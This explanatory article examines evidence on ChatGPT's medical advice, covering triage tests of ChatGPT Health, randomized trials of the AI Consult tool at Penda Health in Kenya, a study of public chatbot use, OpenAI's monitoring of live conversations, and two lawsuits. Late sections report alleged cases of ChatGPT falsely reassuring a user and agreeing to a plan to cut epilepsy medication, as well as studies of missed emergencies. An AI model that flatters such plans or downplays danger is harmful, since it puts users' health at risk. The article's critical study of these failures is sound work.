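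This evidence doesn't refute OpenAI's result. Rao and colleagues published in April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May, so they can't have tested it. The gap between the study's two failure rates also shows that models often reached the right diagnosis after giving an inadequate list. The objection about communication is still serious. OpenAI's panel rated accuracy separately, but people tend to find well-written answers more convincing, so raters who see only the text may judge its facts too favorably. Comparing the model's answers with known diagnoses would avoid this problem.

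### Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health

The most worrying result came from a study done outside OpenAI, with Nadkarni as senior author. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the product could judge how urgently someone needed care. The researchers ran the test on 9–11 January, within days of the product's announcement.

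The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This made 16 variants of each version and 960 responses in total. ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department). Three physicians set the correct answers.

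Half of the responses were to cases with a single correct answer. ChatGPT Health chose correctly in 93.0% of the cases that called for a doctor's appointment within weeks and 76.9% of those that called for one within 24–48 hours. It did much worse on the least and most urgent cases. In 64.8% of the cases where the patient could have stayed at home, it recommended seeing a doctor. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

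The 64 responses behind that last figure came from only two scenarios, though the press widely reported that ChatGPT Health missed half of all emergencies. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. The error rate across all six scenarios was 17%. Six scenarios are far too few to estimate how often the product misses emergencies in general, but the study does show that it could fail badly and repeatedly on an emergency that was still developing.

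Reassurance from family or friends also raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3% in cases where physicians considered two levels of urgency acceptable. Most of the changed recommendations stayed within the acceptable range. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out.

The researchers also examined the banner that directs people to a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms, and in none when the prompt also included normal test results. The researchers called the banner "inverted" relative to risk, but their supplementary figures support a weaker claim. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses where the patient had active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 where the patient had no method. The difference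 is small and based on three scenarios in each group, but the banner's inconsistency is clear and serious.

OpenAI replied that the study measured immediate decisions in a controlled setting, but that real users and the chatbot ask follow-up questions that can change the assessment, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026). The company also told NBC News, in a story Word & Brown reprinted as *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, that it was still improving safety before a wider release.

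In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) made a stronger version of the same argument. The study's prompt had told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question. The three researchers tested five general models on 17 scenarios of their own, with and without such restrictions. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1% when they wrote more like patients and let the models answer freely. In a separate test of an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could write normally. Two Google models showed the same pattern, while two Anthropic models got every attempt right in both formats.

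The format can create apparent failures, but it probably doesn't explain all of them. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the Mount Sinai team's exact prompts, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma case, even though it still had to pick a letter. ChatGPT Health had done so in only one of 16. Its written explanations had also played down the danger, with phrases such as "not clearly life-threatening right now", so its letter choices matched what it had told the patient.

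A weaker model is a more likely explanation. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement, ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than GPT-5.2. The replication researchers couldn't check this because they worked in Australia, where ChatGPT Health wasn't available. They also relied on AI models to write the scenarios and judge the free-text answers. They tested only single messages, so they couldn't show whether follow-up questions solve the problem.

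A later test suggests that newer models do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and two competitors 150 questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in seven cases, or 4.7%, the lowest rate of the three. Among the 50 high-risk cases, it did so in four, or 8%. The questions differed from Mount Sinai's and the test used the general ChatGPT, so the lower rates can't show how much the health product improved.

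## Evidence from clinics, users and lawsuits

All of those tests used written cases. In early 2025, Singhal's team helped study real visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Studies of real care are the most realistic of Singhal's four levels of testing.

### The copilot at Penda Health

Clinical officers provide most of the care at Penda. They have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship, and they see patients of every age with almost any complaint. Penda's AI Consult tool checked their notes for possible mistakes. It ran on GPT-4o, and its instructions covered Kenyan guidelines and locally common diseases.

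An earlier version of AI Consult ran only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In 2025 Penda made the check automatic. Whenever a clinician finished an important part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medications, the software sent the notes so far to the model. The clinician then saw a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell that they could open or ignore, or a red pop-up that they had to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician always made the final decision. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives an example in which a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis but overlooked blood results that pointed to anemia. AI Consult flagged the results, and the clinician added iron deficiency anemia to the diagnosis.

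Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who did not. OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to review the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The reviewers did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about AI. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

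Singhal and the other researchers reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions. The paper also gives the number of visits it took to avoid one error, and the two figures together imply these approximate error rates:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
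| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. By the reviewers' standard, clinicians who had it still made a treatment error in about half of their visits.

Reports of the study usually cite 39,849 visits, but physicians reviewed only 5,666 of them for errors. The total also looks like the result of a typing mistake. The two groups in the paper add up to 39,579 visits, and the total is higher in OpenAI's announcement because it lists 20,859 visits in the AI group instead of 20,589. The difference is too small to affect the results.

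Random assignment and blind review make this good evidence that the tool improved the clinicians' records. It is harder to judge how much the tool improved their care, because the reviewers saw only the notes. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who asked about a symptom but didn't write it down would seem to have missed it. This limitation matters most for history-taking, where the improvement was largest.

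The reviewers also disagreed often. When two of them judged the same visit, they agreed about errors only moderately more often than chance. Such disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to detect rather than creating a false one, so it does not undermine the main result. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and Singhal was one of its four corresponding authors.

### What happened to the patients

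Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after their visits. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered, and Korom and colleagues acknowledged that the study was too small to detect a difference of that size.

The host of The Cognitive Revolution wrongly introduced the study as showing a statistically significant improvement in patient outcomes. In the same episode, Singhal spoke of an improvement in "diagnosis and treatment outcomes", which is closer but easy to misunderstand, because the improvement was in physicians' ratings of the clinicians' decisions.

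Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure. Patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate medication (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they got the prescription they wanted.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the other. Reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice caused harm. The reports included one death in each group, and in both cases the tool had produced red alerts about the patient. The clinician without the tool could not see them. It is unclear whether the other clinician saw them, because the alerts did not appear reliably in the first weeks.

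### Training and coaching

In the first month, clinicians with access to the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as in the other group, where the software ran silently and nobody saw its alerts. Penda then appointed experienced users in each clinic to help their colleagues, coached individual clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, too small to distinguish from zero, and 12.7% afterwards.

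Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for much of this. That is plausible, but during the first month Penda also sped up slow alerts and removed some that made no sense locally, such as warnings about tests the clinics did not offer. The study cannot separate the two effects. Clinicians may also have learned from the alerts, since the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%.

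The improvement took time and effort. The typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 minutes in the other group, a large difference for a busy clinic.

### A larger test of patient outcomes

A second trial at Penda began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which was published on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The authors include three Penda staff and no one from OpenAI. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which again ran on GPT-4o. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

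Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because some clinics' patients were split unevenly between the groups. One clinic contributed 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the AI group, while another contributed 401 and 1,088. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and noted that it was not statistically significant. That figure refers to the adjusted odds, whereas the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

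The trial did confirm that the tool improved the records. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the AI tool. But care did not clearly differ in several areas, including antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs and the treatment of high blood pressure.

Better decisions may not show up in patients' health partly because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. In the first study, reviewers found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better a week later, so most of those errors did no harm that patients noticed in the short term. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

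Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. A panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought their choice was justified in 28%. This trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it may show what happens without the coaching that Penda provided earlier. Some clinicians in the control group may have used AI Consult in the first study and kept the habits they learned, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

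The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, but that comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software. Agweyu and colleagues concluded that any short-term benefit to patients is probably modest. Both studies tested a model from 2024. A newer one might give better advice, but getting clinicians to act on it would be just as difficult.

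### Members of the public using chatbots

At Penda, a trained clinician decided what to write down and which advice to follow. Someone using ChatGPT at home has to do both alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this.

Researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

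| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care. They were worse at naming a relevant condition, with the control group's odds 1.76 times as high as theirs.

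GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the full scenario, but only 65.7% of the time in conversation with participants. The participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. Roughly half of this drop came before the model made a useful suggestion, and the rest after.

The first half is the problem that Singhal's team hopes to reduce by making models ask for missing context. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Wording also mattered, and Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that "very, very small words make very big differences." Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, but one was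 told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The message that got the correct answer, which the newspaper printed, said that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly.

A good follow-up question, such as whether the headache came on suddenly, could have brought out the missing detail. Doctors rely heavily on such questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Singhal said in February that ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions much more often and chooses them better. Connected medical records can also supply past diagnoses and test results, but not details of how a new headache began.

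People seem to welcome a health chatbot's questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 163 people in total, who asked about their own health. Participants valued a chatbot that asked for context, even when the questions delayed its answer by several turns. In a randomized comparison, they rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot. The ratings do not measure whether its advice was more accurate or led to better decisions.

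Asking questions would do less to help people identify the correct conditions among a chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones. A model needs to make clear which possibility matters most and what the person should do about it, though the person may still not do it. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, found that studies of whether people follow chatbots' advice relied largely on people's stated intentions rather than their actions.

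Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, before OpenAI's reasoning models were widely used and well before GPT-5.5. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how often today's ChatGPT misleads people. The participants were also paid volunteers with imaginary symptoms, and sick people might try harder or panic. The more lasting finding is that neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with AI-simulated patients predicted how well people did with the same models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The study did not include HealthBench, but that test does not involve real users either.

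### Monitoring live conversations

OpenAI also looks for mistakes in live ChatGPT conversations, using automated classifiers (models that label text) in a way it describes as preserving privacy. In June 2026 it reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. GPT-5.5 Instant was released during that period and is a likely cause.

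The announcement did not give the starting rate, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many errors remain. In a hypothetical case where ChatGPT gives one billion health responses a week, a 71% fall would leave 2.9 million flagged responses a week if the monitor originally flagged 1% of them, and 29 million if it originally flagged 10%.

The number of flagged responses can also differ from the number of wrong ones, because the monitor can miss errors and flag correct answers. OpenAI did not say how often the monitor does either. If it caught 80% of an old model's errors but only 40% of a new model's, because the new model wrote more convincingly, flagged errors would halve even if the true error rate stayed the same. There is no evidence that this happened, but OpenAI could rule it out by having physicians check a random sample of responses from before and after the model changed.

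Some dangerous answers contain no false statements. A model might describe asthma accurately but advise an appointment tomorrow when the patient needs an ambulance, similar to the failures Ramaswamy and colleagues found in ChatGPT Health. It might also give advice that is correct for most people but wrong for a user who hasn't mentioned that she is pregnant. A monitor that checks facts could pass both answers. A simple count of errors also treats a wrong date and a wrong dose as equal.

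Monitoring still has a clear advantage over the other methods because it covers the questions people really ask, and far more of them than any trial could. Singhal said that in OpenAI's work on sensitive mental health conversations, test results correlated well with patterns in live traffic. A similar correlation for physical health would make the written tests more credible. But neither method tracks users after the conversation ends.

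### Lawsuits over medical advice

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 22 July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, Winters alleges that GPT-4o dismissed dizziness and swings in blood pressure as "not something dangerous", advised staying in a recliner and said that eight to ten more episodes would have to occur before there was serious cause for concern. According to the lawsuit, Winters delayed treatment for about six weeks and nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, in July 2025.

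Winters wants the court to make OpenAI withdraw GPT-4o and suspend Health in ChatGPT until independent auditors find it safe. The alleged harm predates Health in ChatGPT and involved an older model than those it uses, so even if true, the allegations would not show that the current product is unsafe. When OpenAI launched the product the next day, it gave a general warning that ChatGPT can still get medical questions wrong, but this was not a response to Winters.

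The second case concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy and died of a seizure. Her family sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached her on reducing the dose of a prescribed epilepsy drug. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that by 2025 Wan was sending ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week and called it a friend. When she asked about cutting pills without telling her doctor, ChatGPT reportedly agreed and described this as a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told The New York Times they had never heard of the term.

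Both families' accounts are unproven allegations. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but a court would also have to decide whether the advice caused the harm, including whether Winters would otherwise have gone to a doctor sooner.

Even if the claims in these lawsuits were proven, they would not show how often such harm occurs. A lawsuit usually requires a serious injury, a person or family who connects it to the chatbot, and a lawyer willing to take the case. Many people with smaller injuries never sue, and some may not realize that the advice was wrong. Lawsuits also leave out people who went to hospital in time because of ChatGPT's advice. Two lawsuits among hundreds of millions of users could therefore reflect a very rare problem or a small part of a common one.

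The cases are more useful for identifying kinds of failure the tests could miss. Winters describes weeks of reassurance, and Wan's family describes a long, trusting relationship in which ChatGPT supported a risky plan. HealthBench grades one response at the end of a conversation, the Mount Sinai researchers sent single messages, and the participants in Bean and colleagues' study had just started using their chatbot. To find out whether newer models still fail in this way, researchers would need to test them over weeks of conversation with a user who keeps seeking reassurance or permission to stop treatment.
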